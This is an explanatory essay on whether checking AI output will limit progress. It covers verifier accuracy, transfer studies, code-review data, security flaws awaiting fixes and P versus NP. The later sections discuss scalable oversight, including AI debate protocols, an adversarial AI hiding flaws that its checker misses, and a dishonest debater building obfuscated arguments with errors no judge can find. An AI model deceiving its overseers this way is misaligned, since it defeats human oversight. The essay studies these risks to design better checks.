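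The finished verifier agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. It accepted only 1% of the failed attempts in one set and 8% in another, but rejected nearly a third of the successful ones in both. These error rates suit a company that worries about false passes, but a company that has to redo rejected work would redo much of it unnecessarily.

The study also tested whether better models alone make verifiers better. The researchers put a newer model, GPT-5.2, into two older verifiers and compared each verifier's judgments with human labels on two sets of attempts. Agreement rose in three of the four comparisons and fell in the other, and neither verifier matched the new design. This counts against the idea that checking will improve as fast as generation without continued work on how verifiers use their models.

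### Spending more computing on each verdict

Using an existing model more heavily can also improve its verdicts. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this without extra training. A model asked to score attempts from 1 to 5 normally gives each one a single number, so two attempts often tie. The paper's method instead averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If one attempt has a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, it averages 4.6. Another with a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4 averages 4.9, so the method can rank two attempts that would both have received a 5.

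The researchers tested the method on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents do by typing commands into a computer. They gave the verifier pairs of attempts, one successful and one failed, and measured accuracy as how often it scored the successful one higher. Using 20 score levels raised accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%. Repeating the evaluation 16 times and averaging the results raised it from 74.7% to 77.5%. The researchers also split the question "is this correct?" into three: whether the attempt met the requirements, whether its output had the right form, and whether the logs showed errors. Accuracy was between 75.2% and 76.4% with each question alone, and 78.3% with all three together.

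These gains are useful but modest. Sixteen evaluations cost about sixteen times as much as one and removed only about a ninth of the mistakes. Averaging cancels random variation in the model's verdicts, but it can't correct an error the model makes on a task every time. Splitting the question helped about as much for three times the cost.

Kwok and colleagues then used their verifier to choose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 at each task. A single attempt succeeded 83.1% of the time, and at least one of the five succeeded on 92.1% of tasks. The verifier's choices succeeded on 86.5%, achieving a little over a third of the possible gain. The verdicts came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and cheaper model than GPT-5.5. A weaker model could therefore improve a stronger one's results, which is consistent with checking being easier than doing.

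### Tasks that are still hard to check

Verifier's law predicts that AI will do well at tasks that are easy to check, but not that hard checking will become easy. The lasting bottleneck that Catalini and colleagues describe mostly concerns work that is hard to check, such as business strategy or contracts whose faults take years to appear, and the law predicts slow progress there. Taken alone, the law is compatible with AI mastering every task that has an answer key while people still have to check the rest.

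One argument that the bottleneck is temporary is that people can break hard tasks into checkable parts. The commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* argues that more work counts as verifiable once people include its necessary components. But a lease may be a bad deal even if every part of it passes its check.

A more ambitious reply is that training a model on tasks people can check also makes it better at tasks they can't, which is called transfer. Amodei relies on this in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. His examples of tasks that are hard to verify were planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR and writing a novel. He was "almost certain" that a reliable path to them exists because, he said, models already generalise substantially from verifiable tasks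 to others. He compared this with early language models, which generalised poorly when trained on a narrow set of texts and much better when trained on a broad sample of the internet. He gave no measurements, and said any remaining doubt he had was about these hard-to-verify tasks.

Karpathy made a narrower claim in a talk published as the edited transcript *Andrej Karpathy Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*. He complained that models write bloated, ugly code, probably because their training doesn't reward good taste, but said that nothing fundamental prevents this from improving. Both men were talking about how well AI will do such work. Someone would still have to check whether the Mars plan was sound, so transfer ends the bottleneck only if AI also becomes good at judging the plan and people have reason to trust its judgement.

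The clearest measurement of transfer comes from Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained copies of one small model on 5,000 prompts each. They trained one copy on maths problems, using a program to check its answers, and another on open-ended conversation, using a reward model based on human preferences to score its replies. The table compares them with the untrained model and with General-Reasoner, which others had trained on 46 times as many questions, all with known answers and drawn from many subjects. The last two columns show results from conversation tests, in which an AI judge compared each model's replies with those of an older model.

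| Training | MATH500 (maths) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths with an answer key | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| General-Reasoner | 77.0 | 30.3 | 65.0 |
| Conversation with a reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on maths alone produced about 70% of the improvement on Arena-Hard that training on conversation did, and 45% of it on AlpacaEval 2, so maths training does transfer to conversation. But the benefit levelled off. General-Reasoner was trained on far more checkable questions and did hardly any better at conversation. Some of the initial improvement may only reflect a raw model learning to answer questions at all. Conversation training improved maths almost as much as maths training did, even though the reward model was never given an answer key. For developers who want broad ability, this suggests collecting more human judgements,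 which are the expensive kind of ground truth.

Verifiers can also work on problems and models they weren't developed for, mostly when these are similar to the original ones. *HSRM* (2026) describes a small verifier that uses a generator's internal activity. After training on easier maths, it did nearly as well on olympiad problems as a much larger verifier. In many cases, however, one of the eight candidate solutions was correct and neither verifier picked it. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) used AI to write small programs for checking one model's answers, then applied them to another model's answers. The programs often worked well, but a few gave no improvement or made results slightly worse.

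*When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (2026) reports more worrying results from using verifiers' verdicts to train models that answer questions about images. On a maths test, accuracy on new questions rose by 8 points. On MMMU, a test covering many academic subjects, a developer who looked only at the questions used in training would have thought the verifier was helping, because five of six set-ups improved on them. But only two improved on new questions, and average accuracy on those fell by 1.4 points.

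All these studies use tasks that somebody could check, because the answers had to be scored. They therefore can't directly show what happens on tasks that nobody can check. Transfer is also hard to measure in commercial models because, as a speaker in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* points out, outsiders don't know what the models trained on and so can't tell which tasks are new to the models.

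A reader commenting on *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* expects AI to automate tasks that are expensive to check much sooner than tasks that are hard to check for other reasons. That seems right, since money can buy labels for the expensive ones. Tasks can also become easier to check as generators improve. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gave 12 models from a three-year period the same piece of research to reproduce. The earliest attempts were so far off that a check would have had nothing to grade, but later models made steady progress. This was one task, but it suggests that some work looks uncheckable only because nobody has yet produced a decent attempt at it.

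Reed doubts that transfer will help much. He points out that companies still pay engineers to build practice tasks one at a time, which would be odd if skills spread easily. At one supplier, an engineer spends a week on each observed failure. Yin and colleagues' results weaken his claim that there is no compelling evidence of transfer, though being pleasant and helpful in conversation is very different from running a company. His other argument is harder to answer. For most jobs, the internet holds advice and commentary but no record of people doing the work and how it turned out. He compares this to training a chess program on chess commentary instead of games. He thinks simulation can't replace the missing records, because nobody knows how customers or opponents will respond until they do.

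Reed therefore expects AI companies to get their ground truth by deploying models throughout the economy. The bottleneck would still be temporary, but how long it lasted would depend on how quickly feedback arrived. An agent might draft a million supply contracts this year, but if their faults take four years to emerge, those examples couldn't be labeled until then.

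## The case that the bottleneck moves to other work

Suppose AI verifiers become cheap and accurate, and one can check a lease in seconds. The company renting the office still has to decide which office it wants. Someone has to understand what the lease commits the company to, and someone has to sign it. People who expect the bottleneck to move accept that machines can take over checking, and think this remaining work will then limit how quickly things get done. They disagree about which part of it matters most.

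### Liang's model of human effort

Liang thinks the main cost will be saying what is wanted. The model treats a task as a series of E decisions. An AI agent can settle many of them alone because it can predict what the person wants. The novelty of the task, ν, is the share it can't predict, and the person has to spell those decisions out. People also check the output, correct errors and divide the job into pieces. If each kind of effort is proportional to the length of the task, total human effort is:

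H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

Here c_v, c_c and c_d are the effort per decision needed for checking, correcting and dividing, and specifying one decision takes 1 unit of effort. Better agents reduce these amounts, but a task twice as long still takes twice the effort. Effort stops growing with task length only if all four terms fall to zero.

The paper simulates agents of different ability. The table shows the human effort for 1,000 decisions, 30% of them novel, calculated from two of the paper's simulation settings. Neither setting includes dividing the job.

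| | Weaker agent | Better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Saying what is wanted | 300 | 300 |
| Checking | 50 | 20 |
| Correcting errors | 490 | 39 |
| Total | 840 | 359 |

The better agent saves more than half of the effort, and specification's share of the remaining effort grows from 36% to 84%. The settings are made up, so the table illustrates the argument but is not evidence for it.

The second dimension is verifiability, v, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far a program can check the output. For this version, Liang sets human effort per decision at:

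ν(1 − 0.8v) + 0.05(1 − v) + 0.02

The 0.8 reflects how much effort an agent saves by testing its own attempts and fixing them, the 0.05 is human checking, and the 0.02 is coordination. For 1,000 decisions, the formula gives these results:

| | No automatic check (v = 0) | Perfect automatic check (v = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly routine (ν = 0.1) | 170, such as a standard report | 40, such as a simple bug fix |
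| Mostly novel (ν = 0.8) | 870, such as product strategy | 180, such as a new algorithm with a test suite |

Perfect checking reduces the human effort for the novel task to just over a fifth, but a new algorithm twice as long would still take 360 units of effort. According to the paper, knowing whether an output is correct doesn't reveal what the correct output is, so people still have to put effort into specifying it.

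That explanation doesn't fit the formula. If checking had no effect on specification, the new algorithm would take at least 800 units. It takes 180 because the agent can use the tests to settle most of the novel decisions by itself. If it could settle all of them that way, only the 20 units of coordination would be left. The tests probably help because they already state much of what their author wants. If so, writing them both specifies the work and prepares for checking it, and the model doesn't include the hours this takes.

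### Whether people must specify new work

Novelty in this model means that the agent can't predict what a person wants, not that the work is new. An open mathematical problem may take one sentence to state, while its proof takes a hundred pages of new ideas. In *Math 2.0* (2026), an October lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao noted that people increasingly need no special expertise to get AI to solve open problems. Liang had put frontier research among the tasks that need the most human effort, except in fields where machines can check new results. Mathematics suggests that the effort needed to specify a task depends on how many separate things a person wants, however long or original the output is.

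The paper replies that most goals leave some preferences unstated. Someone might think it is enough to ask an agent to turn $10,000 into an app that earns $100,000 a year, then see the plan and realize that they don't want an app that is barely legal or one that will collapse after six months. Each objection adds to the specification, and complex projects lead to more objections. But nearly everyone would make these two objections, so a good agent could anticipate them. People would still have to settle the points on which sensible owners differ.

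An agent could also learn an owner's tastes as it works. If it had a 1/n chance of needing to ask about the nth decision, it would ask roughly 7 or 8 questions in the first 1,000 decisions and probably no more than one in the next 1,000. Liang calls this kind of learning the most likely reason for the model to fail, but wrote in March 2026 that no current system could do it. The paper also accepts that the share of work that is novel shrinks over the years as agents build on earlier tasks.

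Nobody has tested the assumption directly. The paper cites a trial by the research group METR in which AI tools made 16 experienced developers 19% slower over 246 tasks, and attributes the slowdown to the tasks being novel to the tools. But it infers the novelty from the slowdown. A proper test would involve rating each task's novelty before the work began, then checking whether more novel tasks took more human hours and whether this remained true as models improved.

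Liang argues that in creative work, people discover what they want only by reacting to drafts. This is probably true of many novels and product designs, but it is a problem for the idea that the bottleneck moves away from checking. A verifier can't apply a standard that people haven't formed yet, so somebody has to read the draft, and as they read they work out what they want and check the draft at the same time.

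### Choosing problems and understanding answers

In *Kepler, Newton, and the true nature of mathematical discovery*, Patel's March 2026 interview with Tao, Tao said that with AI, generating ideas took almost no effort, so scientists now had to find a way to evaluate them. Scientists can debate one paper and reach a consensus in a few years, but they can't do that if a thousand papers arrive every day.

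Zong and Zhang distinguish verification, which checks whether an idea is correct, from valuation, which judges whether it matters. A paper can be correct but unimportant. Tao's examples mostly concern valuation. For example, Copernicus's model of the planets was less accurate than Ptolemy's, so a verifier that scored theories on the accuracy of their predictions would have rejected the more fruitful one. An idea's fruitfulness also depends on what other people later do with it, so Tao suspected that developers may never be able to train models to judge fruitfulness as they train them on narrower problems.

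People can't see the future either, and they often misjudge which ideas will matter. An AI model that judged importance only as well as a good journal editor could still sort a thousand papers a day. Tao's argument shows that the lack of quick, reliable ground truth about importance limits how good any judge can become, but it doesn't show that the judge has to be a person.

By September, Tao (2026) was emphasising an earlier step. He wrote on the social network Mastodon that the scarce resource was now the identification of a promising problem. Even a rumour that someone is working on one can set off a massive AI effort to solve it first, which gives researchers a reason to keep good questions secret. This was partly a change of emphasis, because OpenAI's *AI is ready for primetime in math and theoretical physics* (2026), a summary of his views from March, already lists choosing the right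 problem alongside checking the result. In his October lecture, Tao argued that solving problems had only ever been a proxy for more valuable goals. The proxy worked while proofs were scarce, but he thinks optimising for it alone now harms mathematics.

Understanding is one of those goals. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that a correct solution is barely progress if nobody can follow it. He describes many AI proofs as cryptic and needlessly complicated. Working through one can take a very long time, and mathematicians get little credit for doing it. As an example of what may follow, he cites Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a problem about whole numbers. Cohn is willing to assume the proof is valid, but it has had little influence because other mathematicians can't fully understand it.

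The example mixes the problem of understanding a proof with the problem of checking it, because people who can't follow a proof can't tell whether it is valid either. With a machine-checked proof, they could rely on the theorem without knowing why it is true. Cohn would answer that people without understanding don't know which theorems to ask for. He also holds that nobody understands anything deeply by passively reading, so even perfect explanations from AI would leave people with hours of work. His argument is persuasive about human understanding, but whether it limits what mathematics can be used for depends on whether AI systems learn to ask good questions as well as answer them.

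If understanding becomes scarce, experts who can interpret AI results may be paid more. The economist Campante draws this conclusion in *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less* from an experiment with readers of a German newspaper. Readers who were asked to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones later trusted the newspaper less, but visited its site more and were more likely to keep their subscriptions. This is only an analogy, since news readers differ greatly from people who use theorems.

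Science had a gap between output and progress long before AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI Snake Oil, call it the production-progress paradox. The number of papers scientists publish each year rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress stayed level or slowed on the measures Narayanan and Kapoor collect. In one survey, scientists judged Nobel-winning discoveries from later decades to be about as important as earlier ones, despite huge growth in funding and staff. The share of prizewinning discoveries that were less than 20 years old fell from 90% in 1970 to 50% in 2015. Narayanan and Kapoor compare using AI to produce more papers with adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay.

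AI Snake Oil admits that every measure of progress has flaws. Prizes might be going to older work only because committees take longer to recognise a discovery. One index of "disruptive" papers, based on citations, fails to pick out AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The figures also don't show whether the bottleneck is checking, the time people need to absorb new ideas, or something else. If the remaining problems are just harder, faster production would help, though AI Snake Oil rejects that explanation. The paradox is a good reason not to measure progress by counting papers, but it is consistent with all three views of the bottleneck.

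### Answering for the result

An AI verifier can give a correct verdict without anyone being accountable for it. If it approves the design of a bridge and the bridge falls, the public will want somebody to explain the decision and compensate the victims. Zong and Zhang add that people must be able to understand and contest the evidence for a scientific claim, which they can't do if they leave it entirely to AI to decide which claims to accept.

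Software organisations already disagree about whether people must review code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports that guidelines from the Debian project and the security group OWASP require a person to review every change, for security and to keep a person responsible. The company StrongDM instructs its agents that people must not review code.

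If the accountable person must understand every item, the work of accountability grows with output, just as checking does. But a factory owner is accountable for a million brake pads without inspecting any of them. Law and insurance could likewise let someone be accountable for automatically checked work without inspecting each item. Suppose 2% of the leases that an AI verifier accepts contain an error, and an error costs $5,000 on average. The expected loss is $100 a lease. If an insurer charges $130 a lease and an hour of a lawyer's time costs $300, the company will probably buy the insurance, and one manager can sign a policy that covers every lease. Making firms liable for the harm their agents do, as Catalini and colleagues propose, would encourage such arrangements.

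An insurer has to know the verifier's error rate, so somebody still needs ground truth to measure it. Errors also have to be spread out, because if a popular verifier misreads the same standard clause in 100,000 leases, all the claims arrive together and the insurer may be unable to pay. And a payment is poor compensation for someone whom a court wrongly convicted, or for a scientist whose field spent years on a false result. In cases like these a person may have to be able to give reasons, so accountability could limit output for much longer than it does for leases.

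Some work may already be slower because nobody is clearly responsible for it. Programmers submit a change to shared code as a "pull request", which somebody normally reviews before it becomes part of the program. ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa*, a Finnish news report, describes an analysis by LinearB, which sells tools to software teams, of 2.7 million pull requests. Changes written by AI agents waited more than five times as long for review as other changes, partly because nobody clearly owned them. In the best-performing organisations, 79% of agents' changes became part of the program within 30 days, compared with 92% of people's. Lower quality might explain some of the difference. Where unclear ownership is the problem, a simple remedy would be a rule that whoever starts an agent owns its changes.

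### Code review as a test case

Software is where AI production has grown most visibly, so it should show where the work goes next. The Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton followed 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026 and compared them before and after they adopted AI coding tools. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, gives the results for coding agents from the November version of their paper:

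| After adopting coding agents | Change |
|---|---|
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Finished pieces of work | +13.7% (borderline significance) |

Firms moved people from producing to checking, as in the office example, but the queue still grew. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that an earlier version of the study found review and merging took 10.48 days instead of 7.03.

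Faros, a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams, reports much larger effects. Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* puts the rise in median review time at 91% in its 2025 data and 441% in its 2026 data. Faros' *AI is making engineers faster. So why does everything feel slower?* shows that the 2026 figure compares high AI adoption with low adoption, rather than one year with the next, and heavy users of AI may differ from light users in other ways. Faros also found 54% more bugs per developer, while Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports.

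All of this fits a shortage of checking, but part of reviewers' work is now deciding what the software should be. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in the summer of 2026. Of the 322 who answered questions about how review had changed, 71% said their own reviewing had shifted towards matters such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. More than half said they spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem. Also, 44% said code authors discussed designs with them less beforehand, while 20% disagreed. Interviewees explained that AI makes it easy to build a design and see how it turns out.

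The head of CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, describes the same shift in Kerner (2026), *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*. Product managers used to filter ideas before anyone wrote code, because engineers' time was expensive. Now that code is cheap to produce, more ideas reach review unfiltered. Part of the extra review time therefore goes to specification that people used to do earlier, and counting all of it as verification overstates the shortage of checking.

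AI review tools haven't eliminated the review backlog so far. In Chen and Stratton's data, 79% of firms had adopted them, but people still did most of the reviewing. Newman and colleagues found that developers who used AI for review didn't report less difficulty keeping up. This is only a correlation, and the most overloaded teams may be the most eager to try the tools. Developers found it more helpful when their organisation gave them time and support for reviewing, or when authors had to improve their changes before submitting them.

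Woodruff points to another limit in the same data. The reviewer already knew the code in 83% of reviews, so a firm's review capacity depends on how many people understand each part of its software. This resembles Cohn's point about mathematics. Hiring more reviewers won't quickly remove this limit.

Chen and Stratton also projected output to 2031. If review continues at its present pace, output rises by 58% and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding, output rises by 341%, to 2.8 times the level in the first case. The second projection holds only if nothing else starts to limit output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) give a reason to doubt that in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They also found that gains in coding shrink before software reaches users. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but people didn't use apps any more than before. Faster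 review would help more apps reach the market, but it wouldn't give people a reason to use them.

Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. Catalini and colleagues' formula uses an elasticity of 1, at which more AI effort can keep raising output while human effort stays the same. At 0.25, if AI and human effort start out equal and have equal weight, doubling AI effort raises output by 21%, and unlimited AI effort raises it by only 26%. The estimate covers all human work in the process and reflects the tools firms had at the time. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers expect AI to relieve these bottlenecks as it improves.

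### Security flaws that wait for a fix

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of security flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) cites a count by the security firm VulnCheck of 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. Only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix.

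A maintainer who receives a report has to confirm that the flaw is real, write a repair, make sure it breaks nothing else, and release it. The two totals don't show which of these steps the reports are waiting for. Some reports may have arrived recently, and maintainers may have fixed others without anyone updating the ledger.

Confirming reports takes effort. TechRadar's *AI is helping coders save time* describes a Linux Foundation study in which AI-generated reports wasted reviewers' time with false alarms and duplicates. Whether confirming or repairing takes longer depends largely on the share of reports that are real. Suppose a report takes one hour to confirm and a real flaw takes four hours to repair. If 10 of 100 reports are real, the maintainer spends 100 hours confirming and 40 repairing. If 90 are real, confirming still takes 100 hours but repairs take 360. A more accurate flaw-finder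 would therefore shift the bottleneck from confirming to repairing, even though neither task would get faster.

If most of the 4,866 reports are waiting for confirmation, human checking is the limit, as Catalini and colleagues would expect. That limit may not last, because an AI system can often attach a small program that triggers the flaw, and running it takes the maintainer far less time than studying the code. If most are waiting for repair, the bottleneck has already moved from confirming flaws to repairing them. AI could draft the repairs too, but someone would then have to check that each one fixes the flaw and leaves the rest of the program working, which would make verification the limit again. The dates when maintainers received, confirmed and repaired each flaw would show where the bottleneck is.

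## Is checking easier than doing?

It takes a maintainer far less time to run a small program that triggers a security flaw than it took someone to find the flaw. People who expect the bottleneck to be temporary tend to think most work is like this. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023) treats "evaluating work is easier than generating it" as a general principle. Sports fans can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and shoppers can choose a smartphone they couldn't build. Leike allows some exceptions, mostly from cryptography. His first example is a famous conjecture in computer science, which supports a weaker claim than people often assume.

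### What P and NP say

Suppose a company moving offices has 100 yes-or-no decisions to make, such as whether the printers go upstairs. It also has a long list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three possible choices. Checking a finished plan means going down the list once. Finding a plan that meets every condition can be much harder, because there are about 10^30 combinations of decisions. Computer scientists call this problem 3-SAT.

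P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For 3-SAT, the proof is the plan. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, some problems, including 3-SAT, have solutions that are quick to check but that no method can always find quickly.

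The word "always" matters because the conjecture is about the hardest cases. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, think AI is unlikely ever to solve the hardest cases of such problems. They suspect that when AI seems to do so, as when AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, it has learned regularities in the cases that nature produces. On the cases people care about, doing may therefore be much closer in difficulty to checking than the theory suggests.

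The gap between solving a problem and checking a solution can shrink even in the hardest cases. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof by its AI, checked in the proof assistant Lean, that refutes the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of 3-SAT grows exponentially. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains that the new algorithm is faster than exponential but still not polynomial, so P versus NP remains open. Checking a proposed solution takes as long as before. Russell Impagliazzo, who helped formulate the hypothesis, worried that such models could leave people mainly verifying what AI discovers, according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions*.

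P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their "yes" answers are easy to check. Its main limit is that NP contains only problems with such easy checks, so the conjecture can't be used to estimate how many of the tasks people are paid to do are easy to check.

### Wentworth's counterexample and Christiano's replies

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), has used this limit to argue that checking is not easier than doing in general. His example is whether a program halts, meaning that it eventually stops instead of running forever. Writing a program that halts is trivial, since it can be one line that prints a word. But no method can decide correctly, for every program, whether it halts. A hard case is a program that searches for a contradiction in the rules of arithmetic and stops only if it finds one.

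Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that a customer doesn't need to be able to judge every possible program. A customer who asks for a program that halts and gets the one that searches for a contradiction can send it back and ask for one that more clearly halts. He compared this to ordering a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile that arrives is 6.0000001 inches tall, the customer can ask for a taller one instead of buying a better ruler.

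A reviewer who sends back everything unclear will reject some sound work. Suppose an agent drafts 100 contracts, 90 of them sound, and a lawyer can quickly see that 60 of those are sound. If the lawyer returns the other 40, a third of the sound contracts go back. That may not matter much when an agent can redraft a contract for pennies. But the policy is safe only if none of the ten faulty contracts looks clearly sound.

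Wentworth argued that an adversary would try to make flawed work look sound by searching for the cases the checker gets wrong. He also pointed out that some claims cover all possible inputs, such as the claim that a piece of software is secure. In his view, reviewing a paper looks easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error, and hardly anyone would feel competent to review if missing one carried the death penalty.

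Christiano answered that under such a penalty nobody would feel competent to write papers either. To delegate work, people need only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. He agreed that showing arbitrary software to be secure is much harder than writing secure software, because a defender has to search everywhere for a flaw that an attacker could have hidden anywhere. But another AI system can do the searching, and a correct claim that a flaw exists is usually easy to confirm. He had looked at entries in a contest for C programs that conceal malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

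Wentworth doubted that such examples prove much. If people couldn't recognise some flaws even when shown them, they wouldn't know those flaws existed, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are none. He added that juries are notoriously unreliable even though a lawyer on each side points out the other's mistakes. Juries might be unreliable for other reasons, such as prejudice. Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take one hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to recognise, and studying fields where events can settle whether a flaw is real. For example, someone who claims that a program is vulnerable can prove it by breaking in.

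Christiano has the better argument about software, where a demonstration can settle a dispute. A business strategy can't be demonstrated this way, or can be only years later, so Wentworth's worry about unnoticed flaws is much harder to dismiss there.

### Three tasks called verification

The two men were partly talking about different tasks, as an example with prime numbers shows. Multiplying 83 by 97 to get 8,051 takes a few seconds. Someone given only 8,051 and asked whether it is a semiprime, the product of exactly two primes, must look for a factor. If they try the primes in order, they find one on the 23rd attempt. For a suitably chosen 600-digit number, nobody has published a method that would answer the question in a practical time. But if whoever made the number also supplies its two factors, a computer can quickly multiply them and confirm that both are prime.

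How hard it is to check work therefore depends on what the generator provides with it. Someone who writes a program that halts can likewise explain why it halts, for example that its only loop counts down from ten. The table shows how the three tasks differ for a program that sorts lists.

| Task | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a solution | Is this list in order, with nothing missing? | One pass through the list |
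| Checking a proof | Does each step follow in this argument that the program always sorts correctly? | Grows with the length of the proof |
| Showing that no flaw exists, without a proof | Is there no list on which the program fails? | No method works for every program |

P and NP concern solutions and proofs that somebody has supplied, while the halting example has no proof. Confirming a reported flaw is a case of checking a supplied solution, because the report can include a list on which the program fails. So a good flaw-finder turns the hardest of these tasks into a series of easy ones, until it stops finding flaws. If it finds no flaw in a program, how much that tells us depends on how well it searches. Suppose 100 of 1,000 programs have a serious flaw. If the search finds 90% of the flaws, 10 of the remaining 910 programs are faulty, or about 1%. If the programs' authors hid the flaws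 well and the search finds only 30%, 70 of the remaining 970 are faulty, or about 7%.

When a task has a single right answer, checking takes at most about as much work as doing the task, because a checker can redo it and compare answers. Redoing the task doesn't work as a check when many answers are acceptable. For example, writing a program that halts doesn't help a checker determine whether someone else's program halts.

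### Work with no written test

All three tasks assume that someone has said what counts as right. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) and the discussion below it, Wentworth argues that most real problems have no such statement. His example is choosing the fridge that best fits his own long-term values. He says he couldn't write a test for that, even one that could consult a perfect simulation of him, because neither what he says he wants nor what he chooses quite matches those values. If an AI system gave him a formal proof that one fridge was best, he couldn't tell whether the proof's assumptions about him were right.

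His other examples have different obstacles. In one, a hundred workers each make one part of an expensive product that fails if any part does. If it fails at launch, a worker may still not know whether their part was to blame. In another, a biology paper may not contain enough information to show whether its result is correct. More tests or another experiment might supply the missing evidence in these two cases. A company that outsources some code could state exactly what it wants in a formal language, but that might take as much work as writing the code, though AI could make it easier. The fridge is the hardest case, because nobody knows precisely what to test for.

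One reader objected that choosing a fridge isn't a mathematical problem, so P and NP have no bearing on it. That seems right, so we can't use computer science to determine whether such choices are hard to check, and any argument from P ≠ NP to everyday work is weaker.

Wentworth also thinks buyers regularly fail to notice faults. He expects that if he researched a random object in his house, he would usually find a fault that he had missed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix what buyers don't notice. But another reader reported that looking into popular products mostly revealed merits he had overlooked, and neither he nor Wentworth offered data.

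Leike and Wentworth could be describing the same shoppers. Choosing a phone is much easier than building one, but the buyer may still miss important faults. Whether checking is easier than doing is a separate question from whether it is reliable, and a firm that releases a million pieces of work a day needs to answer both.

### What a weak judge can learn by asking questions

In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it doesn't trust, rather than only reading what the prover supplies. Suppose a colour-blind man holds two pens that look identical to him, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. The man puts the pens behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, the friend can always tell. If the pens are identical, the friend can only guess, and has about a one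 in a million chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the man can be confident that the colours differ, even though he can't see the difference.

In principle, this method reaches far beyond NP. With a prover of unlimited power, a polynomial-time verifier can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes. But *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that the classical method needs an exact mathematical description of the whole computation, so it fails when some steps are human judgements, such as whether a clause in a contract is acceptable.

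Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a way round this, in which two AI systems defend opposite answers and a person judges the debate. In theory this also covers all of PSPACE, and it works when some steps are human judgements. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates debate with code review. One system, the author, writes a large change, and the other, the critic, claims that a particular function returns a wrong value. The author traces the function step by step. The critic disputes a step that uses a software library, and the author cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the company runs a different version, so the judge only has to look up the version.

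A judge may need to read very little to settle a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses debates in which one side writes down the result of every step of a calculation and the other points to a step that doesn't follow. If the calculation has about a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits (single yes-or-no symbols) to learn which step is in dispute and 3 more to check it. For a billion steps, the total is 33 bits. If real debates worked like this, the amount of human checking would hardly grow as machines did more.

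These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras note in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the honest side may need an exponential number of steps in the original version. Real AI systems can't do that much computation, so the critic may be unable to find the step to point to.

### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that when people debated physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so the honest debater knows it has smaller prime factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no factor below some value X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but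 an honest debater who could reliably tell which, at every further split, could factor the number. The dishonest debater can keep dividing the range, and the claim about each new piece will probably survive a check.

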